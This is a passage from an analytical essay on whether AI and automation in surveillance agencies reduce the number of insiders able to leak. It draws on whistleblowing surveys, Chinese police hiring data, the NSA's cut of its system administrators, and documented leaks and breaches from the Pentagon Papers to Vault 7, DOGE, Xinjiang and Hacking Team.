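The rate is six in 1,000 among employees who knew of wrongdoing, a group closer to the pool of potential leakers. With that rate, Grimes's formula gives a 99% chance of a leak within ten years for 100 insiders and a 44% chance for ten. The rate is probably far too high for a security service. It is based on fewer than 30 people, and the share was only 0.2% in 1992. Also, the most common wrongdoing in the survey was waste from a badly managed programme, which a civil servant can mention to a journalist without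 risking a long prison sentence.

In a 1983 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, 69% of those who knew of misconduct had not reported it. The main reason, which 53% gave, was that nothing would be done, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In 2010 the Board instead asked all respondents what would matter to them if they saw wrongdoing the next day. A belief that nothing would be done would matter to 54%, fear of suspension, demotion or dismissal to 37%, and a belief that someone else had already reported it to 34%. The last figure suggests that many civil servants recognise the volunteer's dilemma in their own work.

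People's stated motives may be misleading, though. Only 16% said a cash award would be important to their decision, but in one condition of the Californian experiment a $5 reward tripled the share who reported. Fear of punishment may also influence people more than they admit.

In 2010, 42.5% of people who had reported wrongdoing said that others had identified them as the source, and about a third of those identified felt they had faced reprisals or threats. The most common forms were shunning, harassment and poor appraisals. One inspector general told the Merit Systems Protection Board that circumstantial evidence often gives an anonymous source away. Another advised against anonymity if only a handful of people knew the facts, because a named whistleblower can more easily prove later retaliation. This is the anonymity effect from the models. The advice works only where courts will hear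 a complaint of retaliation.

In the same survey, about 1% of respondents had personally suffered reprisals or threats for reporting, but many more saw it happen. According to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023), the share of employees who had experienced or observed retaliation against whistleblowers was 8.1% in 2010, 14.3% in 2016 and 6.5% in 2021. The report also covers other forbidden practices, such as discrimination and nepotism. In the job group that includes police and prison officers, 39% had seen or experienced at least one of them, nearly double the share among accounting and budget staff.

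Employees' confidence in reporting violations safely appears to have been low by late 2025. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, ran its own survey that November and December after the government cancelled the official one. Of 11,083 respondents, 22.5% were confident that they could report a suspected violation without retribution. The sample may overrepresent unhappy employees, and the figure isn't directly comparable with earlier surveys.

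Federal employees were reporting wrongdoing despite their low confidence, however. PEER's *Whistleblowing Surges as Avenues for Relief Dwindle* (2025), a press release from an advocacy group, had reported in June that disclosures and retaliation complaints by federal employees were surging, even as the White House removed the heads of the offices meant to protect whistleblowers. Many agencies were losing staff at the time, so the surge fits Grimes's suspicion that rapid cuts unsettle those who remain, though employees may simply have seen more wrongdoing.

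### Knowing that there is something to report

In the experiments, anyone who could report knew exactly what had happened, but real employees are much less sure. The most common concern in the 2010 survey was having enough proof, which 74% said they would worry about. The survey also found that 58% would wonder whether the event counted as wrongdoing at all, and the same share would wonder whether it was serious enough.

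Automation could make such doubts worse for some staff and settle them for others. A police officer who receives a name and a risk score, without the evidence behind them, can hardly tell an unjust detention from a justified one. An engineer who maintains the scoring system can read its rules and see how many people it flags for praying or travelling abroad. None of these studies varied the share of the work done by software, so the size of either effect is unknown.

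Employees also see wrongdoing outside their own workgroups. Of the federal employees who had seen wrongdoing in 2010, 49% had seen it elsewhere in their agency and 8% at a contractor or vendor. If software replaces a workgroup, employees in neighbouring groups can no longer see what happens there, even though their own jobs have not changed.

Automation's effect on insiders' sense of responsibility is harder to predict. The people in the experiment by Choo and colleagues held back when another person could speak instead. Insiders can't leave reporting to software that reports nothing, so someone whose colleagues have all been replaced might feel more obliged to act. Or they might feel that the system made the decision and that they aren't responsible for it.

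### From civil servants to secret police

A secret police officer faces a far heavier penalty than anyone in these studies. Participants in the Californian experiment gave up $2.50 from average earnings of $29, and a federal employee typically risked a stalled career. The officer and the officer's family may risk prison. Experiments with small costs can't show how quickly reporting falls as the penalty becomes that severe. In Kopányi-Peuker's games, raising the cost from €5 to €8 made a clear difference only in groups of three, but even the higher cost was less than the volunteer stood to gain.

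The officer also has fewer places to report wrongdoing. Most federal employees who reported wrongdoing told someone inside the government, and they trusted the media less than any official body to keep their names secret. In a police state, reporting to a superior may mean reporting to the person who gave the order. Some people who would have gone to an inspector might then turn to a journalist abroad, while others would say nothing. We can't estimate how many would do each from a survey of people who do have inspectors.

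## Staffing data: who is replaced and who is still needed

If AI systems take over the jobs of potential leakers, agencies that buy AI should end up with fewer staff. The most direct evidence comes from Chinese police forces and points to a modest fall in recruitment, nearly all of it among officers who work on the street.

### Police recruitment after facial recognition

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, examined whether facial recognition helps the Chinese state suppress unrest. They searched 2,997,105 procurement contracts that governments at all levels in China issued between 2013 and 2019, looking for sales by the 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI. Police and other public security bodies signed 28,023 contracts with these firms. To track staffing, they collected records of the posts that local police departments advertised and filled, and sorted the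 posts into field jobs, such as street patrol, and desk jobs.

The average prefecture, the level of government below a province, hired 59 police officers a year. Where police had bought more facial recognition, they hired fewer officers a year later. Each additional standard deviation of contracts was associated with a fall of 0.072 standard deviations in hiring, or about six officers, according to the study's online appendix. The share of desk officers among the recruits was 4.7 percentage points higher.

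In a typical department, 14 of 32 recruits took desk jobs. At that ratio, the average prefecture would hire 33 field recruits and 26 desk recruits a year. After the extra purchases, it would hire about 27 field recruits and still 26 desk recruits. So the police apparently hired fewer people to watch the streets and just as many to work with the camera recordings. Beraja and colleagues similarly suggest that AI may replace patrol officers while the police still need desk officers to analyse its output.

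An agency that wanted fewer leaks would rather replace desk officers than patrol officers, because an officer at a desk may see the whole list of people to arrest, while a patrol officer sees one arrest at a time.

The fall in hiring is less certain than the shift to desk work. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 fewer recruits to no reduction, so it is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. In an earlier draft, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2021), which measured contracts and hires on a nearly logarithmic scale, the fall was significant at the 5% level. The shift to desk work is significant at that level in both versions.

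Neither result shows that AI caused the change. To test whether unrest leads the police to buy AI, Beraja and colleagues compared places where the weather encouraged or discouraged protest, which comes close to a natural experiment. For hiring, they adjusted only for revenue, population, and fixed differences between places and between years. Police who had just faced protests bought more AI, and they may have recruited heavily at the same time, leaving fewer vacancies a year later. Cameras and software may also have used up money for salaries. Or unrest may have fallen, since the study found that weather favourable to protest led to less unrest where the police had already bought a lot of facial recognition. The police would then need fewer patrols even if no machine did a patrol officer's work.

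Lower recruitment also shrinks a police force slowly. If officers serve for thirty years, a permanent 10% cut in recruitment takes thirty years to make the force 10% smaller. The data cover only recruits, so they can't show whether anybody lost a job.

The contracts predate AI models that can read and summarise a case file. Facial recognition does work that officers once did on the street, while the newer tools in Hainan's courts and at ICE do clerical work, so desk jobs may be replaced next. Comparable staffing figures for 2025 and 2026 are hard to find for police, censors and content moderators. PORAC's *AI in Law Enforcement* (2025), a brief from an association that represents Californian police officers, discusses the risks of AI for labour and privacy.

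### The people behind Chinese surveillance

Six fewer recruits per prefecture is a small change in a system that depends on millions of people. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, has studied that system through local governments' yearbooks, which report on their own work. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he says he thinks the system relies mainly on labour and organisation, and he rejects the common view that it relies mainly on facial recognition and big data.

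| Group | Pei's figure |
|---|---|
| Uniformed police | about 2 million |
| General informants | 9.8 to 15.4 million |
| People on the two main watch lists | 7.3 to 12.7 million |
| Secret police China would have at East Germany's ratio | about 8.5 million |

The last row is a comparison with the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which had one employee for every 165 inhabitants. At that ratio, China's counterparts, the Ministry of State Security and the political security units of the ordinary police, would have more than four times as many people as China's entire uniformed police. Pei gives no headcount for this force in the interview but calls it relatively small.

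Pei attributes the difference mainly to the way the Communist Party spreads the work, rather than to technology. Universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned enterprises watch people on behalf of the security agencies, and party committees at every level coordinate them. Most informants are unpaid. China needs few secret police because it has so many helpers, which suggests that a regime can confine its most damaging secrets to a small group of professionals without automating anything.

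Much of the work is physical. Local officials and informants have to check where the people on the watch lists are. Around politically sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. Watching 1% of the people on the lists this way would take between 365,000 and 635,000 watchers.

Pei also doubts that technology saves money. Facial-recognition cameras need constant cleaning, data networks are prone to faults, and both need regular upgrades. Local governments pay about 85% of China's domestic security costs, and many were short of cash when he gave the interview.

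He may underrate the technology. He acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part of the system works, because most research relies on hardware purchase records and the technical details are highly classified. Yearbooks probably record meetings and recruitment drives better than what software did. But Beraja and colleagues, who worked from purchase records, hold a compatible view. They do not think that China's political stability depends mainly on AI, at least not yet.

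Pei's total of 2 million police officers also raises a doubt about the hiring data. It works out to an average of about 5,800 officers in each of the 344 prefectures in *AI-tocracy*. Recruiting 59 people a year would replace 1% of them, too few to make up for ordinary retirements. The records therefore probably miss many recruits, and the true fall in recruits may differ considerably from six.

### Who knows something worth leaking

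Most of these millions know too little to belong to the pool of potential leakers. In the interview *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), Pei said that only about 3% of the information from general informants concerns people the party regards as enemies, such as dissidents and members of the banned Falun Gong movement. The rest describes what is going on in society. The police also run their own spies. According to a police gazette from Shaanxi province, about 10% of these spies infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches. Another 40% watch places such as railway stations and libraries, and the remaining half pass on whatever they hear.

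Information in such a network flows upwards. An informant could tell a journalist who had recruited them and whom they had spied on. That might matter a great deal to the target, but it would reveal little about the system. The same is true of grid attendants, each of whom patrols an area of about 1,000 people and reports problems through a phone app. Covering the whole country would take about 1.4 million of them. A member of a five-person team could testify about how one target was treated, though perhaps not about why.

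The people who pass instructions down and combine reports on their way up know far more than grid attendants do. Each year the party's central Political-Legal Committee sets an agenda for domestic security, which lower-level committees pass on through a series of meetings. Anyone at these meetings learns what the party wants done. Officials who combine reports from many grids can see patterns that no single attendant sees.

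Pei says this information is really tough to combine, and that this is one reason grid management is still a work in progress. Language models are well suited to such work. If they took it over, the state could keep nearly all its informants and attendants while cutting many of the people who understand what the reports show when combined. Total staff numbers would hardly change, but the pool of potential leakers could shrink a lot. Facial recognition seems to have had the opposite effect, reducing the number of recruits while leaving the better-informed desk jobs in place.

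Pei found most of his figures in the yearbooks that local governments publish to report their accomplishments, so he did not need leaks for them. If software did more of the work, local officials might have less to report.

### The NSA's plan to replace its administrators

The NSA openly planned to improve security by replacing most of its system administrators with machines. Its director, Keith Alexander, told a conference in 2013 that the agency was cutting their number by about 90%. According to iTnews' *NSA to fire nearly all sysadmins*, the agency had about 1,000 system administrators, and Snowden had been one. Alexander said that people were transferring data and securing networks, which machines could probably do better. The agency added that these efforts began before Snowden's leaks and had since accelerated.

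Administrators often have bulk access, which is permission to read or copy a large share of an organisation's records. Cutting 900 of them would shrink the agency's staff by only 3%, based on Grimes's count of 30,000, but it could remove many of the people able to copy as many files as Snowden did.

In *Protecting Against Leakers*, Bruce Schneier approved of the NSA's move, arguing that limiting the number of trusted people is the best defence against leaks, but he said it came too late and dealt with a "tiny part of the problem". He wrote that as many as 4 million people, including contractors, held top-secret or higher clearances from the US government. A clearance only makes someone eligible to see secrets, so far fewer people would have known about any one programme. But a contractor or analyst without administrator powers can still leak whatever their work requires them to read.

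Alexander was also introducing two-person control, which requires two people to be present for certain tasks. Schneier thought this would make it harder for one person to betray the agency, but noted that it can double personnel costs. An agency that adopts it may have to employ more insiders to prevent leaks, which works against a plan to cut their number.

Three years later, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA had adopted after Snowden. One was to reduce the number of users with privileged access, meaning more access than normal work on a system requires. The agency reported that it had done so in July 2013, but the Inspector General found that it had not.

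Before Snowden's disclosures, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. Staff had listed them in a manually updated spreadsheet, which the agency could no longer produce. In the summer of 2013, it revoked some users' access and made them reapply. This gave the agency its first reliable count, but it reported this as a reduction. The number of privileged users then rose steadily.

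Something similar happened with data transfer agents, the people the NSA allows to move data using removable media. The agency's list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leaks. In early 2014 the NSA made everyone reapply, received fewer applications than its unsupported estimate of the previous number of agents, and declared the task complete. The number of agents grew over the next twelve months.

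The audit doesn't show whether the NSA met its 90% target. It covers all privileged users, a wider group than administrators, and the public version blacks out the numbers. The agency may have replaced many administrators and given similar powers to other staff. It made some progress, including new tiers that limited each administrator's access to what their tasks required. In its response, the agency said its mission changed daily with world events and it needed knowledgeable people to administer its systems.

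So an agency with great technical expertise and a strong motive failed to reduce privileged access in three years. The same plan might work better today, because current AI can do much more of an administrator's job than the software of 2013 could. But somebody would have to administer the AI, and that person might have even wider access.

Leaks and breaches continued. i360Gov's *NSA still vulnerable to insider threats, watchdog found* mentions a 2016 breach of the NSA's own hacking tools, which it links to Russian sources. Packet Storm mentions Reality Winner, an NSA contractor arrested in 2017 for leaking a classified report. Neither case proves that cutting administrators was useless, because nobody knows what the administrators who were cut would have leaked. Leaking a single report doesn't require an administrator's access, so the cut is unlikely to have prevented Winner's disclosure.

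*The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), a second audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General, still recommended that the agency identify every desktop computer on its network and work out how to monitor users on the machines not yet covered. Most of the audit remains secret.

### The jobs that automation adds

Automated systems also need people to build, install and maintain them, and many of those people work outside the agency. In the Chinese data, 1,095 facial-recognition firms won at least one public security contract, and they averaged about 26 contracts each. A 2018 contract with a city police department in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could cover at least 30 million people. The engineers on such a project have to know whom the system should recognise and what data it draws on.

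This work continues after the first sale. Firms that won a public security contract following local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half. Not all of these products were for the police, but the increase suggests that the firms were expanding. If so, part of the workforce moved from police stations to vendors, where the recruitment records used by Beraja and colleagues would not have captured it.

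Maintenance staff are numerous but usually know less. The average prefecture bought about 60,000 surveillance cameras between 2013 and 2019, according to Beraja and colleagues. Someone who cleans or repairs the cameras learns where they are, which could help people avoid them, but not whom the police are looking for.

Countries that import Chinese equipment may have a different mix of insiders. Pei argues that they can buy the technology but not the Communist Party's reach into society or its many volunteers, so they will not achieve as much control. They will also have fewer local participants who could expose abuses, though foreign engineers may know a lot about how the system works.

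Some of the new jobs involve looking at surveillance footage. Flock sells licence plate cameras that US police use in thousands of communities. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* reported that the company was using freelancers, some of them in the Philippines, to review and classify images of people and vehicles in the United States. Flock had found them through Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and their tasks included transcribing licence plates and recording the make and colour of vehicles. Slashdot's summary under the same title adds that workers sometimes completed thousands of annotations in two days.

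Freelancers labelled examples to train Flock's software, which then reads the plates of passing cars itself. A company can therefore add cameras without hiring proportionally more labellers. Wilkins (2025) joked in the online magazine Futurism that a company like Flock hardly needs AI, just an army of sweatshop workers, which exaggerates the freelancers' role.

Labellers see fragments of many people's lives but probably not the searches that police run, so few could show that an officer had misused the system. They could still reveal what the company was teaching its software to detect and that it was sending footage abroad. 404 Media learned both without needing a labeller to come forward. Flock had accidentally left training materials and an online panel for tracking the work open to outsiders, and several people tipped off the reporters. Companies need written instructions and online tools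 to manage remote workers, and can expose the instructions or tools by mistake.

The panel also listed workers by name, which allowed 404 Media to find some of them on LinkedIn. Records of who labelled what would also help an employer trace a leak. But a freelancer in Manila may feel little loyalty to an American camera company, and would be harder for US authorities to prosecute than an employee in the United States.

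Better models may reduce the need for labellers, but new features can create more work for them. Flock had recently begun advertising a feature that detects screaming, and the workers' tasks included labelling audio.

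## Government insiders with bulk access

Unlike Flock's labellers, an administrator with bulk access might disclose more than hundreds of clerks once could. That could offset a cut in the number of insiders. The best-known American leaks show that one person can now take much more material than before, though the public may only ever see a little of it.

### From 7,000 pages to terabytes

In 1967, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara commissioned a secret history of the Vietnam War, later known as the Pentagon Papers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers* (2007), 36 analysts produced 3,000 pages of history and 4,000 pages of government documents. Only 15 copies existed. RAND, a research centre that worked for the military, held two of them, and a reader needed permission from two of the three former officials who had deposited them. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst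 who had briefly worked on the study, got that permission in 1969 and photocopied the study with a former colleague.

Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave military reports and diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks, a site that publishes secret documents, in 2010. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies had begun to share such material more widely to help analysts connect information from different sources. A junior analyst could therefore read cables from embassies all over the world without special permission, as could a great many other people in the military and the State Department.

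Edward Snowden, who worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, used his system administrator credentials to copy NSA files (BloombergQuint, 2016). The agency's other administrators, roughly 1,000 in all, may not have had the same access.

Joshua Schulte, a software engineer, wrote hacking tools for the CIA. In 2022 a jury convicted him over the theft of the agency's tools, which WikiLeaks had begun to publicise in 2017 under the name Vault 7. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), people on the network that held the tools shared administrators' passwords, and most of the sensitive tools were not kept in separate compartments. Many of Schulte's colleagues could probably have taken the same files.

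| Leaker | Had access to | Copied | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg | RAND's copies of the study | about 7,000 pages | 134 documents in the New York Times, about two thirds of the study in a later edition |
| Manning | a classified network with very many users | hundreds of thousands of reports and cables | most of what she copied |
| Snowden | NSA networks | unknown, with official estimates of about 1.5 million documents | a small share |
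| Schulte | the CIA's network for developing hacking tools | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes, by the CIA's estimate | nearly 9,000 documents and files |

Accounts of these leaks often confuse access with copying. The House Intelligence Committee (2016) estimated that Snowden stole 1.5 million classified documents. But according to an article from The Century Foundation, a think tank, senior intelligence officers said they could only guess at the number. The NSA's director said the agency could count only what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded, and the head of military intelligence assumed that he took everything he could reach. The 1.5 million figure is therefore a better guide to what Snowden could access than to what he copied.

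The CIA's estimate of how much data was stolen is even less precise, with an upper figure about 190 times the lower one, because the network was not adequately monitored. The agency learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. Even the lower figure equals 11.6 million pages of text by the CIA's estimate, more than 1,600 times the length of the Pentagon Papers.

The amount that reached the public grew much less. TechTarget's *CIA unaware of Vault 7 theft until WikiLeaks dump* puts the Vault 7 release at nearly 9,000 documents and files, compared with the 134 documents in the New York Times. Leslie Gelb, who directed the Vietnam study, estimated that the newspaper had printed about 5% of it. A fuller edition, which a senator had entered into the Congressional Record, still lacked 34% of the study, and the National Archives did not release the rest until 2011.

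Yet that 5% set off a constitutional battle over whether the government could stop newspapers from printing secrets. A Washington Post editorial said at the time that the story was essentially not new, but that nobody had seen such irrefutable documentation. Ellsberg knew the study well enough to hold back four volumes on diplomacy, so that critics could not accuse him of harming peace negotiations. Someone who copies a million files can't have read them all. In Snowden's case, the House Intelligence Committee concluded that the vast majority of the documents had nothing to do with electronic surveillance or privacy. The committee was hostile to Snowden, but its conclusion is what one would expect of such a large collection of intelligence files.

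Growth on this scale would far outweigh a cut in staff from 1,000 to 100 if only volume mattered, but an average doesn't show how rarely such a leak might happen. At the lower of Grimes's two rates, an agency with 100 insiders would almost certainly go ten years without one. A thousand clerks would leak less at a time but more often, and each clerk might know about a different office or a different kind of abuse.

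### Why automated enforcement pools data

Suppose the police want software to identify people at a demonstration and check whether any of them have received money from abroad. To name a person, the software has to compare the face a camera recorded with the photographs in an identity register. It needs phone companies' subscriber records to find the person's phone, and bank records to find payments. Each organisation keeps its files for its own purposes, so the software also needs an identifier that appears in all of them, such as a national identity number, to join the records.

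An officer investigating one suspect could have requested these records one at a time from a clerk in each organisation. Software that checks thousands of people needs standing access to all the files, and the simplest way to provide it is to copy them into one place. An administrator there may be able to read more than any single clerk could. Pooling therefore removes the clerks who answered requests but gives other insiders much greater access.

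Governments have been working to combine their data. Hmaidi and Arcesati report in *Shanghai police-database breach exposes lax data protection* that Beijing is trying hard to integrate its surveillance data. In the United States, the January 2025 order creating the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) directed it to work with agencies to make their systems interoperable. The order's stated purpose was efficiency rather than enforcement, but records pooled for one purpose can later be used for another.

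People can pool records without software, as McNamara's analysts did when they gathered scattered files into one collection. Without their work, Ellsberg would have had no such study to copy. But the analysts also wrote 3,000 pages of explanation, which helped readers see what the government had done and why, while a database that joins faces, phones and payments may contain none.

### The copy of the Social Security records

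Charles Borges was the chief data officer of the US Social Security Administration, which issues the numbers that Americans use as identification. In August 2025 he told several congressional committees and the Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers, that DOGE staff at the agency had made a live copy of its NUMIDENT database. NUMIDENT holds what people submit when they apply for a Social Security number, including their citizenship, race and parents' names.

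The Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025) describes how this happened. In June 2025 a DOGE-aligned employee asked for a cloud account to hold the data. It soon became clear that DOGE staff wanted to administer the account themselves, although agency policy reserved that job for a separate infrastructure division. A career official warned in a risk assessment that unauthorised access to NUMIDENT would be catastrophic and recommended that the project not use real data. A DOGE-affiliated official approved the transfer anyway, and in July the agency's chief information officer formally accepted "all risks".

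Borges was responsible for the safety of the agency's data but could not see into the account. He learned what was happening from colleagues, some of whom sent him emails and approval forms, although he understood that the agency's lawyers had advised staff not to answer his questions. He could expose the project without disclosing anyone's personal records. His complaint was about the people with bulk access, and the evidence came from employees who assessed risks, processed requests and kept records, jobs that software might well take over.

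The agency denied the claim, and Borges was forced to "involuntarily resign" soon afterwards, according to an article on Rep. Larson's website. In January 2026, however, the Justice Department had to correct what the agency had told a court about DOGE's access. The correction is attached to a letter from a lawyer for the unions suing the agency in *AFSCME v. SSA* (Swift, 2026). In it, the department confirmed that a DOGE team member was still searching NUMIDENT four days after a judge had barred the team from personal data. The department also reported that in March 2025 the team shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. The agency discovered this only in a much later review and could not establish exactly what data the team had shared.

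The correction makes Borges's account more plausible, but it doesn't mention the cloud copy he described. The outside server was a different system, which the team used about three months before that copy. American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?*, a newsletter from a group that sues for government records, goes too far in treating the correction as apparent confirmation of his allegations.

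American Oversight also describes a second whistleblower's allegation that a former DOGE engineer told colleagues he had taken NUMIDENT and a file of death records to use at his new private employer. If this is true, an insider used bulk access to take records on more than 500 million living and dead people without revealing any government wrongdoing. Bulk access creates opportunities for theft as well as whistleblowing.

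Another complaint, from June 2026, alleged that DOGE had planned to list 2.7 million people as dead in order to trigger immigration enforcement (Bracken, 2026, *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’*). A copy of the death records could show that living people were on the list, but a whistleblower would need an email, a memo or testimony from somebody involved to show why officials had put them there.

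Sometimes, though, a list is enough to cast doubt on an official explanation. In April 2025 a DOGE engineer sent the head of the Social Security Administration the names of 6,300 immigrants who had just lost their permission to stay. The engineer said all of them were on a terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records. According to the Government Accountability Project, the list included eight minors, one of them 13.

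### Shanghai and Xinjiang

Two Chinese police collections became public even though no insider is known to have released them deliberately. In the summer of 2022, an anonymous user of a hacker forum offered to sell a Shanghai police database for 10 bitcoin, then about $200,000. The seller claimed it held more than 23 terabytes of data on a billion people. Xiong, Ritchie and Gan reported for CNN, in *Nearly one billion people in China had their personal data leaked*, that for more than a year anyone who knew the database's address could open it without a password. CNN verified more than two dozen entries from the seller's sample but could not get into the database itself.

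Most of the contents concerned the public rather than the police. They included names, identity numbers, addresses and calls to report family disputes and rapes, which criminals could use for extortion. But in *Chinese public databases leaks reveal growing dissatisfaction with authorities*, Hmaidi also found clues to how the police worked. Their database held a delivery company's records of where to leave parcels, which suggest where people are during the day. The police had put the files in one place without properly joining them. Dates appeared in three formats, and 76% of the people in a sample had no ethnicity listed. Officers could easily look up one person, but software could not easily have used the data to predict crimes.

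CNN also found a record of a Shanghai resident whom police summoned in 2018 for using Twitter and allegedly reposting "reactionary remarks" about the party and its leaders. That entry is evidence of political policing because it records what the police did and why. One case doesn't show how common such summonses were, but someone with the whole database could have counted them.

The database in the Shanghai breach had no password, which was an avoidable mistake. McGregor (2022) argued in Fortune that the breach was inevitable because China collects so much information on its citizens. That seems too strong, although keeping more data in more places does make such mistakes more likely. The authorities may suffer little political damage from them. According to Hmaidi and Arcesati, censors promptly removed public reactions to the breach, and the authorities did not acknowledge it.

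The Xinjiang Police Files exposed far more about the apparatus. An outsider hacked police computers in Konasheher and Tekes counties and gave tens of thousands of files to Adrian Zenz, a researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in the United States. *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022) describes internal speeches by senior officials, instructions for armed guards at the detention camps and more than 5,000 photographs of people whom police had taken in. Zenz could confirm that 2,884 of those people had been detained. In the speeches, officials told guards to be ready to shoot anyone who tried to escape from the camps, which China had described as vocational schools whose students could take leave.

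The files also included spreadsheets on about 286,000 people, nearly the whole population of Konasheher county. Like the Shanghai files, these contained personal data, but they also recorded who was in a camp or prison. Zenz calculated from them that more than 12% of the county's adults from ethnic minorities were in some form of detention, over 64 times the national imprisonment rate. This calculation required records from across the county, which a guard who knew only one camp could not have provided.

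Zenz campaigns against the Chinese government, so the files needed independent checking. Reporters from 13 media organisations did their own checks, including matching photographs to places. Zenz compared the files with earlier leaks and found that the files included a complete copy of one of the Xinjiang Papers. He concedes that someone could plant false documents to discredit researchers, but thinks only the Chinese government could have produced so much consistent material.

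In Xinjiang, data breaches have supplemented insider leaks rather than replaced them. Zenz lists seven collections of internal or semi-public documents that came out between 2019 and 2022. Anonymous sources in the region supplied the Xinjiang Papers, the China Cables and the Karakax List. Zenz obtained a fourth collection through social media groups that local officials used, and a fifth was a report that a Chinese university had published. The Police Files came from a hack, and he could not tell whether the seventh, a police database from Urumqi, the regional capital, was leaked or hacked.

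The sources in the region supplied much less material but chose it well. The Karakax List covers only 311 detained people, but gives the reasons for their detention and for decisions about releasing them. The Xinjiang Papers show what President Xi Jinping and other leaders wanted, while the spreadsheets show how many people the local authorities detained. The hacked files also contain some evidence of what leaders wanted, in a 2018 speech by the minister of public security. Zenz writes in *Public Security Minister’s Speech Describes Xi Jinping’s Direction of Mass Detentions* that the speech supports estimates of one to two million detainees and shows that Xi backed the campaign.

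The Xinjiang authorities also learned which records would be damaging if leaked. In October 2019 they ordered a clean-up of local data and moved files to secured databases and offline systems, focusing particularly on lists of people's detention status. The Police Files end in 2018, before that order, so a later breach might contain just as many names but much less information about what happened to those people.

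### Dividing and logging access

Authorities don't have to give any insider such wide access. They can store records separately, let each employee open only what a task requires, and log who opens what. After Vault 7, the CIA's investigators recommended dividing knowledge, tools and people in this way. They also had some evidence that better protection works, because they judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have a better-protected folder on the same network, which held the final versions of the hacking tools. That folder was also harder to remove because it was several terabytes in size. Size can help protect a database from an insider, but the Shanghai police database leaked despite being large.

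Many agencies know about these measures and still don't apply them. The CIA admitted that it had moved too slowly even after successive breaches at other US agencies, partly because its teams put building weapons ahead of securing them. Nine years later, GAO's *DOGE* (2026) found that four agencies had given DOGE teams access to more than 23 systems, but the auditors could not determine how much access the teams had. Two more agencies did not answer when asked which systems the teams could use. A Treasury bureau that handles federal payments had not implemented any of the auditors' six earlier recommendations.

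Logs that identify a leaker can also expose an agency's own lawbreaking, for example by showing that an official searched for a political opponent. Part of Borges's complaint was that nobody outside the former DOGE group could see what it was doing with the data. An agency can keep poor logs to hide its own misconduct, but it may then be unable to trace a leak. It could avoid this by monitoring ordinary staff closely and exempting a favoured few, as long as it can trust them.

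AI allows stricter limits on access. Instead of opening files, an officer could ask an AI system which residents of a district have recently travelled abroad. The system would search the joined records with its own permissions and return a list of names. The officer could leak the list but not the database, and might not know why the system had chosen those people. An agency could therefore pool its records without giving most staff bulk access.

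However, the people who build, test and repair such a system often want real data. Managers approved DOGE's request for it, even though developers normally test software on sanitised records. Someone also has to investigate when the system returns the wrong names, which is hard to do without looking at the files behind them. How many people need such access would depend on how much of this work AI can do.

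If the system logs the questions staff ask it, that log could be the most damaging file in the agency. A request to list everyone who was near a protest shows what the police wanted from the data, which ten million phone records alone don't. An insider who could read the log would have far less to copy than Snowden did, and might expose more. The agency could delete the log, but then it wouldn't know how its own staff use the system.

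None of these limits would have stopped Borges, who needed only a few emails and forms, and colleagues willing to talk to him. An agency would have to automate the approvals as well as the searches to prevent a disclosure like his.

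## Leaks and breaches at surveillance and censorship vendors

An agency can restrict what its own staff see and still depend on a vendor whose employees know how the agency's systems work. Vendors keep source code, contracts, support tickets and sales brochures, often for several governments. Since 2015, journalists and researchers have obtained internal files from at least six vendors. The files show a lot about what the systems can do and who buys them, but usually less about whom the buyers target and why.

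### Hacking Team

The Milan company Hacking Team sold governments Remote Control System, spyware they could install on a computer or phone without the owner noticing. *Surveillance technology company Hacking Team hacked* (2015), an article from the European digital rights group EDRi, reports that 400 gigabytes of the company's data appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent on 5 July 2015. Staff emails and invoices also appeared on the company's own Twitter feed. *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)*, a case study from the cyber defence research centre CCDCOE, reports that about 80% of the spyware's source code became public.

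A client list in the data named police and security services in 13 countries, including Sudan, Russia, Ethiopia, Hungary and the United States, according to OCCRP's *Online Surveillance Firm ‘Hacking Team’ Gets Hacked*. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had already identified some of the client countries, and the leaked emails confirmed all of those it had named. It had also sent Hacking Team two open letters about attacks on Ethiopian journalists in the United States, but received no reply.

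A hacker using the name Phineas Fisher claimed the attack. IBTimes UK's *Who hacked Hacking Team?* reports that Fisher had taken 40 gigabytes from another spyware company, Gamma International, a year earlier. The case summary *Hacking Team* says the data probably came through the computers of two system administrators, and it criticises the company's weak passwords and lack of limits on access to sensitive data. The intruder thus exploited two insiders' bulk access, though neither had decided to disclose anything.

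The same summary describes a hidden switch that could disable the customers' software. Once the switch became public, every customer had to stop using the product, so a single breach interrupted surveillance in many countries at once. Engadget's *How spyware peddler Hacking Team was publicly dismantled* (2015) reports that the company told customers to stop immediately.

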